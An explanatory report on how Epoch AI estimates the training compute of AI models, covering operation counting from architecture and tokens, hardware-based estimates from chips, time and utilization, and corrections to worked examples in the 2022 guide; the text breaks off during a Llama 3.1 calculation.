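# How Epoch AI estimates the training compute of AI models

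## What training compute is and why outsiders estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the final version of an AI model. Researchers use it to measure scale because models with more training compute tend to perform better. Some AI regulations also apply only above a set amount of it. Developers often don't disclose the figure, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes the largest public database of such estimates. Its methods are based on *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a January 2022 guide by Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho and Pablo Villalobos. The guide describes how to estimate training compute either from the model's architecture and amount of training data, or from the number of chips used, their speed and how long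 they ran.

### A network small enough to count by hand

A neural network is a formula containing numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. For example, a network might estimate the price of a house from its floor area, number of rooms and age. Two neurons in the middle each multiply these three inputs by three parameters of their own and add up the products. One output neuron multiplies those two results by two more parameters and adds up the products. This network has 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 parameters. Real networks also add a constant and apply a nonlinear step at each neuron, but these require so little computation compared with the multiplications that estimators usually ignore them.

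In the forward pass, the network computes its guess from the inputs. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to a running total, so 8 parameters take 16 operations. In the backward pass, the training program compares the guess with the true price and works backwards to find how each parameter should change. For each parameter, the program multiplies the error at the neuron it feeds into by the value it multiplied in the forward pass, and adds the result to a running total. The program also uses the two output parameters again to carry the error back from the output to the two middle neurons. It doesn't carry the error back to the inputs because there is nothing to adjust there.

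| Step | Multiply-adds | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: inputs to middle neurons | 6 | 12 |
| Forward: middle neurons to output | 2 | 4 |
| Backward: changes to the output parameters | 2 | 4 |
| Backward: error carried to the middle neurons | 2 | 4 |
| Backward: changes to the first six parameters | 6 | 12 |
| Total for one house | 18 | 36 |

Each of these operations is one FLOP, or floating point operation ("floating point" is the usual way for computers to store numbers with a fractional part). The backward pass here takes only a little more computation than the forward pass, 20 FLOP against 16, because most of the parameters are in the first layer. When Epoch AI counted operations in a simple linear network, the two passes required the same number in the first layer, but the backward pass required twice as many in every later layer. In a network with dozens of layers, the first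 has little effect on the total, so the backward pass takes close to twice as many operations as the forward pass.

One full pass through the training data is an epoch. If the data hold 4,000 houses and training lasts five epochs, the network goes through 20,000 forward and backward passes, and its training compute is 20,000 × 36 = 720,000 FLOP. Each update of the eight parameters takes another 16 FLOP, but developers usually update them only once per batch of many examples, so estimators can leave this out. The total of 720,000 FLOP is about the same as for the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's learning machine of 1958. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the Perceptron at 7e5 (700,000) FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4 at up to 3e25.

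Language models learn from text, which is measured in tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word. Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and made a single pass through 2 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, the page that documents the database's columns. Some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only part of the network. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and only these count toward training compute.

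### Units

FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. NVIDIA's V100 chip has a peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so a V100 running at full speed for a day would perform 1.08e19 FLOP. "FLOPs" can mean either the amount or the speed, and the textbook *How to Scale Your Model* warns that many sources use it for the speed.

Miscounting multiply-adds causes a larger error. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as a single instruction, so some software for measuring compute counts the pair as one operation. Chip makers count it as two when they advertise peak speeds. Sevilla and colleagues also count two, so that their compute figures are consistent with those speeds, and Epoch does the same. Anyone who treats a paper's count of multiply-adds as FLOP will get a figure that is too low by a factor of two.

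Older papers often give compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the amount of computation a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s does in a day, or 1e15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds = 8.64e19 FLOP. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time. The guide rounds it to 1e20 FLOP, which simplifies mental arithmetic but makes figures converted this way 16% too high.

### What goes into the total

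The total covers the training of the final model, including pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large general dataset. Under the current rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, another page of the database's documentation, it also covers the training of any pretrained base models that the developer used as components. So if a company takes another firm's language model and trains it further, the total includes the compute the other firm used to train the original model.

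The guide excludes trial runs from training compute. Developers tend to train many versions of a system before they settle on one, and some use software to search through thousands of designs. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that this work is important, but papers seldom report how much compute it used. Excluding it can lower an estimate a great deal. When OpenAI estimated the compute behind Neural Architecture Search, a 2010s project, it counted all 12,800 networks that the search had trained and got 1.9e21 FLOP, or about 1.5e17 FLOP per network. Under the guide's rule, only the training of the winning design would count.

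Training compute can also include the compute used to produce training data. Most of the training compute for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two of DeepMind's Go-playing programs, went into simulating the games they learned from.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Epoch AI lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, but defines its main figure as pretraining plus fine-tuning, so adding the two would count fine-tuning twice. The column is mostly empty, as 709 entries name a base model but only 260 give a figure for fine-tuning.

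Finally, every operation counts the same whatever the number format, meaning how many bits each number takes (32 in FP32, 16 in BF16, 8 in FP8). OpenAI used this convention in 2018, in a footnote that AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces, and Epoch doesn't adjust for format either. For some older models the relevant arithmetic was on whole numbers, and Epoch counts those operations instead. The convention keeps the counting simple, but a chip can run several times faster with shorter numbers, so two models with the same training compute may have needed very different amounts of chip time.

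### Why outsiders do the counting

*Please Report Your Compute* reviewed the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 and found that none stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as a number of FLOP. The article attributes this more to a lack of reporting habits and tools than to secrecy. Software can measure operations during training, but the article reports that it often counts too many or too few. It calls for papers to report compute so that others can repeat experiments, compare models fairly, see who can afford to train large systems, and write rules for the largest.

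Secrecy has since become the larger obstacle. Sevilla, now Epoch's director, told Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that the leading laboratories had grown more reluctant to share details. He found this understandable up to a point because the numbers also help competitors. He described his group's job as "a bit of detective work" to find out which cluster and chips a laboratory used, and for how long.

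Both methods are older than the guide. In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published an OpenAI post called "AI and Compute", which estimated the training compute of about 15 systems. Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted operations. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by training time, peak speed and an assumed utilization (the share of peak speed that a run achieves), usually 0.33. They used both methods where they could, checked most of the results with the systems' developers, and aimed to be right within a factor of two to three. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaFLOP/s-days and the chip-based method gave 0.0058.

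Sevilla recalls that very little followed, and that out of frustration he and Villalobos began to list about a hundred important papers with the resources behind each. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues posted the guide on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, on 20 January 2022. They described it as largely based on "AI and Compute", with more explanation, and hoped it would help standardize estimates. It has worked examples, a table of operation counts for common types of layer, and typical chip speeds by year for papers that do not name their hardware. Epoch was founded three months later, in April 2022, according to its *2022 impact report*. All six of the guide's authors were on the founding team of seven listed in *Announcing Epoch*.

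### Growth estimates and the database

Within a month, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) made the first large use of the methods in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which gathered 123 milestone systems and divided their history into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, roughly in step with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After that, it doubled every 5.7 months. From late 2015, the training compute of a separate group of far larger models, starting with AlphaGo, doubled every 9.9 months.

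This was much slower than OpenAI's 3.4 months. In the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's small sample and to its fitting one trend to what were really two. That explanation is plausible, but the division into two trends is open to question. They picked the "large-scale" models by intuition and justified the choice with a statistical threshold afterwards. The 9.9-month figure is based on only 16 models, and they acknowledge that they lack confidence in the distinction.

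| Source | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | about 15 systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | roughly 10x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 systems, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x |
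| Epoch AI, 2024 | notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1x |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5x |

Epoch AI's 2024 update, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, had three times as many estimates. It also dropped the intuitive grouping and defined frontier models as those in the top ten by compute when they were released. Epoch summarized recent growth as 4–5x a year, but the separate results vary more widely than that. Growth at the frontier after 2018 was 4.2x a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3x with them. Epoch also checked the 4–5x range against known models. Starting from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4x a year gives 1e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and 5x gives 3e25. Epoch's own estimate for GPT-4 was 2e25.

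The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* as updated on 5 November 2026, is growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. This does not show a speed-up since 2024, because it covers a different set of models than the earlier figures. The 2024 update had already found growth of about 5x a year for leading language models after mid-2020.

The database behind these trends began as the dataset for the 2022 paper. By late November 2026 it held over 3,700 models dating back to 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Each model must have reliable documentation and must have learned from data, which excludes purely theoretical designs. Epoch marks about 1,100 entries as notable, for example because they advanced the state of the art, cost over a million dollars to train or had over a million monthly users. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse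 before 2010, with only 215 entries from that earlier period in the June 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. In the November copy of *Records*, only 1,429 of 3,731 entries (38%) have a compute figure.

### Which method comes first

If the developer has published a figure, Epoch enters it, but someone still has to check the unit, which may be multiply-adds or petaFLOP/s-days. Without a published figure, Epoch prefers to count operations from the architecture and the data. The hardware method is its second choice because it usually depends on a guess about utilization. OpenAI used the same order in 2018.

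Sevilla and colleagues advise using both methods where the information allows, as a sanity check. Llama 2-70B is one model with enough detail to do this. Counting operations gives 8.4e23 FLOP, while Meta's reported chip-hours, with an assumed utilization of 40%, give 7.7e23, a difference of 9%. A tenfold difference would mean one of the inputs was wrong, perhaps because of a misread unit or the wrong number of tokens.

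## Counting operations from the model and its data

To count operations, an estimator needs to know how much computation one forward pass takes and how many examples the model trained on. Each connection between two neurons takes 2 FLOP in the forward pass and about 4 in the backward pass, so training uses about 6 FLOP per connection for every example, three times the cost of the forward pass alone. Epoch AI's guide gives this formula:

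training compute = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × examples × epochs

If a paper doesn't state the number of examples, an estimator can multiply the batch size (the number of examples the model processes between updates) by the number of batches.

In most layers of a language model, each parameter is one connection, and the model uses it once per token. A forward pass then takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and the formula becomes:

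training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama 2-70B, 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens gives the 8.4e23 FLOP mentioned earlier. The token count includes repeats, so a model that goes through 1 trillion tokens four times has trained on 4 trillion. Some developers report the size of the dataset, and others report the number of tokens processed. The number processed already includes repeats, so multiplying it by the number of epochs would count them twice.

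### Why the backward pass takes twice as much

Nearly all the computation in a large network is matrix multiplication, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of parameters. A reply in *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter*, a forum thread for developers of the machine learning library PyTorch, explains that each multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the parameter changes and one for the error. Each of these two takes as many operations as the forward multiplication.

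Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla examined the exceptions in a post for Epoch AI. The first layer sends no error back, so a network with most of its computation there has a ratio close to 1:1. Updating the parameters takes 2 FLOP per parameter with the simplest method and about 18 with Adam, which is more elaborate. If batches are very small, even the simplest method can raise the ratio to 3:1.

Epoch AI measured the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass operations in small networks. One network had 150,528 inputs, which put nearly all its parameters in the first layer, and its ratio approached 1:1 as the batches grew. Another had a single input, and its ratio fell from about 3:1 with small batches to 2:1 with large ones.

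Neither exception matters much for large language models. With 25,000 tokens in a batch, the forward and backward passes take 150,000 FLOP per parameter, while an Adam update takes 18. Training also adjusts the first layer's input vectors, so the error has to be propagated back through that layer too.

Two appendices of the guide still use a ratio of 2.5, probably left over from an earlier draft. The appendix on recurrent networks multiplies the forward pass by 3.5 instead of 3, which makes estimates 17% too high. The appendix on dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, uses 5 FLOP per parameter in the backward pass instead of 4. This doesn't affect its main conclusion that dropout saves no computation, because the software usually multiplies the switched-off neurons by zero instead of skipping them.

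### Formulas for common layers

When a paper describes the architecture but not the cost of a forward pass, an estimator can add up the layers. These are the main formulas from the guide, without small terms:

| Layer | Parameters | FLOP in a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, N inputs and M outputs | N × M | 2 × N × M |
| Convolutional, D filters of size K × K × C, on an H × W image with C channels and stride S | D × K² × C | 2 × K² × C × D × H × W / S² |
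| LSTM, N inputs and M outputs | 4 × (N + M) × M | 8 × (N + M) × M per item in the sequence |
| Attention, width w and context length L | 4 × w² | 8 × w² + 4 × w × L per token |
| Embedding, V tokens and width w | V × w | 0 |

An LSTM is an older type of layer that processes a sequence one item at a time. Attention layers let a language model relate tokens to one another. Their width is how many numbers represent each token, and the context length is how many tokens the model processes together. The attention row covers the usual case, in which the combined outputs of the layer's parallel parts, called heads, have the full width.

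Parameter counts are a poor guide to the compute used by convolutional layers, because these layers slide small filters across an image and reuse the same parameters at every position. Sixteen filters of size 5 × 5 × 5 have only 2,000 parameters. If the layer applies them at 200 × 200 positions, it needs 2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 1.6e8 FLOP per image, or 80,000 FLOP per parameter instead of 2. The stride is the distance between neighbouring positions, so a stride of 2 gives a quarter as many positions as a stride of 1.

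Embeddings cause the opposite error. An embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model only looks up the row it needs. The table for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, holds 0.93 billion parameters, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). Some models also use the table in their output layer, where it does take part in a multiplication, so the count for those models should include its parameters once.

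### The Transformer example

The guide applies these formulas to the larger model in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The result is 6.97e18 FLOP, but one of the inputs is wrong. The corrected figures here and in the next example are this report's own, not Epoch's.

The translation model has six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. Each encoder-decoder pair has three attention layers and two fully connected blocks. Every attention layer has 16 heads, and the guide gives each head 64 inputs. But *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes a design in which each head takes the full width of the model as input, which is 1,024 here, and only its outputs have size 64.

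With sentences of 20 tokens, as the guide assumes, the cost of one attention layer per token changes as follows:

- With 64 inputs: 2 × 16 × (64 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) = 2.6e6 FLOP
- With 1,024 inputs: 2 × 16 × (1,024 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) = 8.5e6 FLOP

| Part of the calculation | Guide | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer, per token | 2.6e6 | 8.5e6 |
| One fully connected block, per token | 1.7e7 | 1.7e7 |
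| All six encoder-decoder pairs, per token | 2.5e8 | 3.5e8 |
| Output layer, per token | 6.1e7 | 6.1e7 |
| Forward pass, per token | 3.1e8 | 4.2e8 |
| Training, 7.5 billion tokens | 6.97e18 | 9.3e18 |

The token count is 300,000 batches multiplied by 25,000. Each batch held about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. These count as 25,000 rather than 50,000 because source tokens go through the encoder and target tokens through the decoder, so it takes one of each to use the whole model once.

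The shorter formula confirms the correction. For the model's 213 million parameters, it gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion = 9.6e18 FLOP, within 3% of the corrected total. It works well here because the model uses one matrix for both its embeddings and its output layer, so almost every parameter is used in multiplication. Vaswani and colleagues give a higher figure, 2.3e19 FLOP, but they used the hardware method and assumed that each chip sustained 9.5e12 FLOP/s, about two and a half times the speed implied by the operation count.

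The guide's result is 25% too low, which is a small error for this kind of estimate. The error may have survived because a parameter count that should have exposed it looked correct. Epoch AI's database documentation repeats the example and counts 2.1e8 parameters, in line with the 213 million in the paper. The counts match because two mistakes nearly cancel. The wrong input size removes about 53 million parameters from the attention layers, and counting the shared matrix three times adds about 61 million.

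### The image-sequence example

The guide's other example has a far larger error. It describes a network that reads sequences of 20 images, each 400 × 400 with five channels. A convolutional layer with the 16 filters described above processes each image with a stride of 2. Its output goes to an LSTM with 256 outputs, followed by a small fully connected layer that gives the answer. Training lasts 10 epochs of 100 batches, with 128 sequences per batch, so the network processes 2.56 million images.

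For the convolutional layer, the guide multiplies by the area of the image twice, when one of those factors should be the area of the filter:

- As printed: 2 × 400² × 400² × 5 × 16 / 2² = 1.02e12 FLOP per image
- Corrected: 2 × 5² × 400² × 5 × 16 / 2² = 1.6e8 FLOP per image

The printed figure is 6,400 times too high, which is the ratio of the two areas (160,000 to 25). The guide leaves out the LSTM's 1.31e9 FLOP per image because it looks negligible next to that figure, but the LSTM accounts for 89% of the corrected FLOP per image. The corrected total is 3 × 2.56 million × 1.47e9 = 1.1e16 FLOP, while the guide gives 7.9e18, about 700 times as much. A V100 chip running at 30% of its peak speed would need five minutes for the corrected amount and 58 hours for the printed one.

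Epoch AI's early draft of the guide had the same mistake in its table of layer formulas. By January 2026, the published guide had the correct formula in the table but still used the wrong one in the example. In May 2026, the database documentation still had the wrong formula in its table, along with the Transformer example and its result of 6.97e18. Both tables also appear to include the number of channels one time too many in the formula for transposed convolutions, which image generators use to enlarge images. An estimator working on an image model should check these formulas against the connection rule, which counts 2 FLOP for each parameter at each position where the layer uses it.

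### Mixture-of-experts models

For mixture-of-experts models, the formula counts only active parameters, the ones used to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Most of its layers contain 257 small networks, called experts, whose parameters total 11.3 billion per layer, and each token passes through only a few of them.

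- With active parameters: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP
- With all parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0e25 FLOP

Using the total parameter count would make the estimate 18 times too high. Including or excluding the embedding table changes the result by at most 2.5%, since the table has only 0.93 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, counts 6 × active parameters per token, including the output layer but not the input embedding.

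The usual count also leaves out recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but the usual count remains 6.

### Long contexts

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. In an attention layer, the model compares each token with the others in its context to decide how much weight each should have, and then adds up information from them in proportion to those weights. These steps multiply numbers calculated from the text, not parameters, so their cost grows with the length of the context. Each step takes 2 × width × context length FLOP per token in every layer. The two together take 4, and the backward pass raises this to 12:

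attention FLOP per token = 12 × layers × width × context length

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses this formula for a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens. Attention adds 12 × 32 × 4,096 × 8,192 = 1.29e10 FLOP per token. The 7.5 billion parameters outside the embedding add another 4.50e10, so attention accounts for 22% of the total of 5.79e10. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI chips and software, calculates training FLOP in the same way.

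A standard Transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so attention takes as much computation as the parameters do when the context is about six times the width. Small models are narrower, so they reach that point at shorter contexts. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), attention makes up 18.8% of the FLOP for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens. Meta's Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384, so by this rule attention would match the parameters at a context of about 98,000 tokens.

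Some estimators halve the attention term. In most language models, each token draws only on earlier ones, so on average it needs only half of the comparisons. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) halves the term for a forward pass of Llama 3 405B through a million tokens and still gets 4.1e18 FLOP for attention, compared with 8.1e17 for the parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares several published formulas and finds that one from 2021 includes the unneeded comparisons. In the example with 7.5 billion parameters, halving the term would lower attention's share from 22% to 13%.

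The calculation should use the context length from training, which may be much shorter than the longest the finished model accepts. Developers also often pack several documents into one context and prevent tokens from drawing on other documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts attention at only about 2% of pretraining FLOP under such a scheme.

Newer designs need their own formulas. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counts operations for a model in which only 8 of 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 use a method whose operations per token don't increase with context length, so applying the standard term to all 32 layers would overstate the operations for full attention fourfold. In GLM-5, another model in the paper, a small component scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest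 scores.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training on that token takes the usual 6, for a total of about 8 FLOP per active parameter.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimates that this stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and took about 6e23 FLOP, which closely matches 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion = 5.9e23. The stage used nearly a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining, so an estimate for R1 that covered only pretraining would be noticeably too low. Epoch AI also observed that public discussion of R1 often confused the two stages.

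The factor of 8 assumes the model trains on every answer exactly once. An answer the developer discards requires only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while one used for three rounds of training requires 2 + 3 × 6 = 20.

### Why not measure the operations directly?

A profiler is software that records what a program does as it runs, and some profilers report FLOP. Hobbhahn tried several on 13 image classifiers while preparing the guide. Most of the profilers agreed on the forward pass once he allowed for their different ways of counting multiply-adds.

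The tools had trouble with the backward pass, and most didn't count it at all. A method based on NVIDIA's profiler did, but it missed some operations and repeated others, in one case counting a single operation 16 times. Its totals also should have grown in proportion to the batch size, but didn't. With the repeats removed, the ratio of backward to forward operations was mostly around 2:1. An estimator who has a model's code can therefore use a tool to count the forward pass and multiply by three to estimate the total for both passes.

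Direct measurement is still not routine. Ding and colleagues report that the standard recordings of training runs on GPUs, the most common AI chips, contain no FLOP count, so their benchmark calculates it from the architecture. Recordings from Google's TPUs do include one. Better profilers, the tools that make these recordings, would still be of little use for most of Epoch's database, because they have to run during training and outsiders usually have only a description published after training has finished.

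## Estimating from chips, time and utilization

Some developers report their hardware but not their model's size or training data. An estimator can then use the hardware method:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Papers often combine the number of chips and the training time in one figure. For example, 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days. The estimator then identifies the chip and the number format and looks up the peak speed for that format on the manufacturer's data sheet. Finally, the estimator chooses a utilization, because training runs never reach the peak speed.

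Epoch AI's guide works through ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that completes pictures pixel by pixel. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, but didn't state the number format. The guide assumes 16-bit numbers, since a large company had good reason to use the faster format. The V100's data sheet gives a 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s (1 TFLOP/s is 1e12 FLOP/s). The guide would normally assume a utilization of 0.3 to 0.4, and it picks 0.3 because only networks with suitable dimensions can use the chip's full speed:

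2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125e12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

### Reading the data sheet

A data sheet lists several peak speeds for the same chip. Recent GPUs have both ordinary arithmetic circuits and tensor cores, which do only matrix multiplication but do it much faster. Shorter number formats raise the speed further. Some sheets also give a "sparse" peak, which assumes half of the parameters are zero and the chip skips them. According to the guide, the sparse peak is relevant only to running finished models, so a training estimate needs the "dense" peak, which is half as high.

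| Speeds that are easy to confuse | Peaks in TFLOP/s | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| A100: FP32 on ordinary circuits or TF32 on tensor cores | 19.5 or 156 | 8x |
| A100: TF32 or 16-bit, both on tensor cores | 156 or 312 | 2x |
| H100: BF16 or FP8 | 989 or 1,979 | 2x |
| GB200: dense or sparse BF16 | 2,500 or 5,000 | 2x |

The H100 speeds come from NVIDIA. For the GB200, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides NVIDIA's figure for a 72-chip rack by 72, then halves the result because NVIDIA's figure is for sparse computation.

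The labels on peak speeds can mislead too. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) lists the A100's FP32 peak as 156 TFLOP/s, but explains that this is the tensor-core speed. The tensor cores reach it with TF32, which ignores the last 13 bits of each 32-bit number. An estimator who used the ordinary FP32 speed for a 16-bit run on tensor cores would get a compute estimate 16 times too low.

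The MedBERT paper reports training a medical model for a week on one V100, but doesn't state the number format or whether tensor cores were used. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of 4. At a utilization of 0.3, the estimate is 2.3e19 FLOP using the V100's peak speed with tensor cores, and 5.7e18 FLOP using a quarter of that speed.

When a paper doesn't state the number format, the guide suggests assuming FP32 for work before 2019, the fastest 16-bit format for large company models, and the software's default for academic work. Most of the PhD students consulted for the guide made no effort to speed up their training. Epoch now uses a language model to classify number formats, with an error rate of 4% on 192 test models.

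The peak speed also has to be the one the developer used to calculate utilization. *Format-Aware Fusion* trains with 4-bit numbers but compares its speed with the BF16 peak, so its utilization can exceed 100%. Multiplying that percentage by the chip's higher 4-bit peak would overstate the compute.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

Chips often wait for data from memory or other chips. Even matrix multiplication on its own doesn't reach the peak speed on the data sheet. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a practical maximum of 794.5 TFLOP/s for the H100, which is 80% of its peak. The project's training runs on 128 chips averaged 558 TFLOP/s per chip, or 56% of the peak.

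Utilization also depends on the size of the model. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s. The models with 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters reached 48–52%, while the smallest (160 million) and the largest (6 billion) had much lower utilization.

Adding chips can also lower utilization. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's utilization for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 43% to 41% when Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips. Meta kept the total batch size the same, so each group of chips had less work per step. In the long-context stage, utilization was 38%.

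Software and tuning can matter more than any of this. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues calculated in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) how long models would take to train on academic hardware at 100% utilization. Untuned runs took six times as long, which implies a utilization of about 17%. Better settings made training 4.3 times faster on average. Ding and colleagues found that, with the same model and hardware, training could be three times slower in one framework than in another, even with the best settings for each.

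Large runs also lose time to failures, since one broken chip can stop thousands of others. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, but still spent over 90% of that time on useful training. Reported utilization often leaves out this lost time, so an estimator who starts from calendar days has to subtract it separately.

### Model utilization and hardware utilization

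Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's forward and backward passes require. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts recomputed operations. Training compute excludes recomputed operations, so the formula should use MFU.

*MLSYSIM* (2026) lists an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8% for Google's PaLM, which trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. Using the HFU instead of the MFU would make the estimate 25% too high. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a similar gap in a run on 256 GB200s, where the reported MFU was 26% but counters built into the chips measured 34%. DataHub's March 2026 copy of Epoch's database has separate columns for MFU and HFU.

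Monitoring software often displays a third figure, "GPU utilization", which is the share of time a chip is doing anything. It can be close to 100% when MFU is only 20%, so it can't replace MFU in the formula.

### Choosing a utilization

If the developer doesn't report utilization, the guide suggests 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks. Epoch's current documentation gives 30–50% as typical for large runs and recommends comparing with similar models from the same period. The next table shows how well assuming 40% would have worked. The guide cited the first four values in 2022. The values for EngGPT2, a language model pretrained for about 235,000 A100-hours, and Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, come from *EngGPT2* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

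| Model or project | Reported utilization | Estimate assuming 40% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 25% | 1.6x too high |
| GShard (Google) | 39% | 3% too high |
| NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft, 2021 | 43–52% | 7–23% too low |
| LaMDA (Google) | 56.5% | 29% too low |
| PaLM | 46.2% | 13% too low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38–43% | 7% too low to 5% too high |
| Deep Ignorance | 56% | 29% too low |
| EngGPT2 | 21% on average | 1.9x too high |
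| Beam | 21% steady, 18% on average | 1.9x to 2.2x too high |

The default works well for Llama 3.1 but badly for Beam, partly because Beam's chips have a much higher peak. Each Beam chip did about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work, or 21% of its 2,250 TFLOP/s peak, while each Llama 3.1 chip did 380–430 TFLOP/s out of a peak of 989. Beam is also a mixture-of-experts model, so its chips have to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts. The Beam report doesn't separate the effects of these two causes, but both suggest that a default based on older models and chips can be too high for newer ones.

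### Beam and Llama 3.1 by both methods

Beam's pretraining ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 chips. At the peak speed given in Beam's report, the chips would have performed 2.6e25 FLOP in that time.

| Method | FLOP | Relative to operation count |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counting: 6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens | 3.3e24 | 1x |
| Hardware, 40% utilization | 1.05e25 | 3.1x |
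| Hardware, 21% utilization | 5.5e24 | 1.6x |
| Hardware, 18% utilization | 4.7e24 | 1.4x |
| Hardware, 18% utilization for 77% of the time | 3.6e24 | 1.09x |

The steady 21% overstates average utilization because the chips took time to regain speed after each of the 103 restarts, typically 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal. Neither utilization figure accounts for the time lost to failures, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the final model.

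Rounding in the 18% figure could explain about a third of the remaining 9% gap. Another possible cause is the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. If the 77% applies only to the other 20.2 days, the hardware method gives 3.35e24 FLOP and the gap disappears.

The hardware method is harder to apply to Beam's later training. Utilization fell to 13.7% in a stage with contexts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% at 512,000, but these figures leave out attention, which accounts for more of the computation in long contexts. Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip-days of pretraining. Around four fifths of those chips were generating answers, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Assuming 40% utilization for all the chips would give 2.3e25 FLOP, which is seven times the pretraining compute and almost certainly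 far too high.

Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's token count as 15.6 trillion.

- Hardware method: 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s × 0.41 = 4.5e25 FLOP
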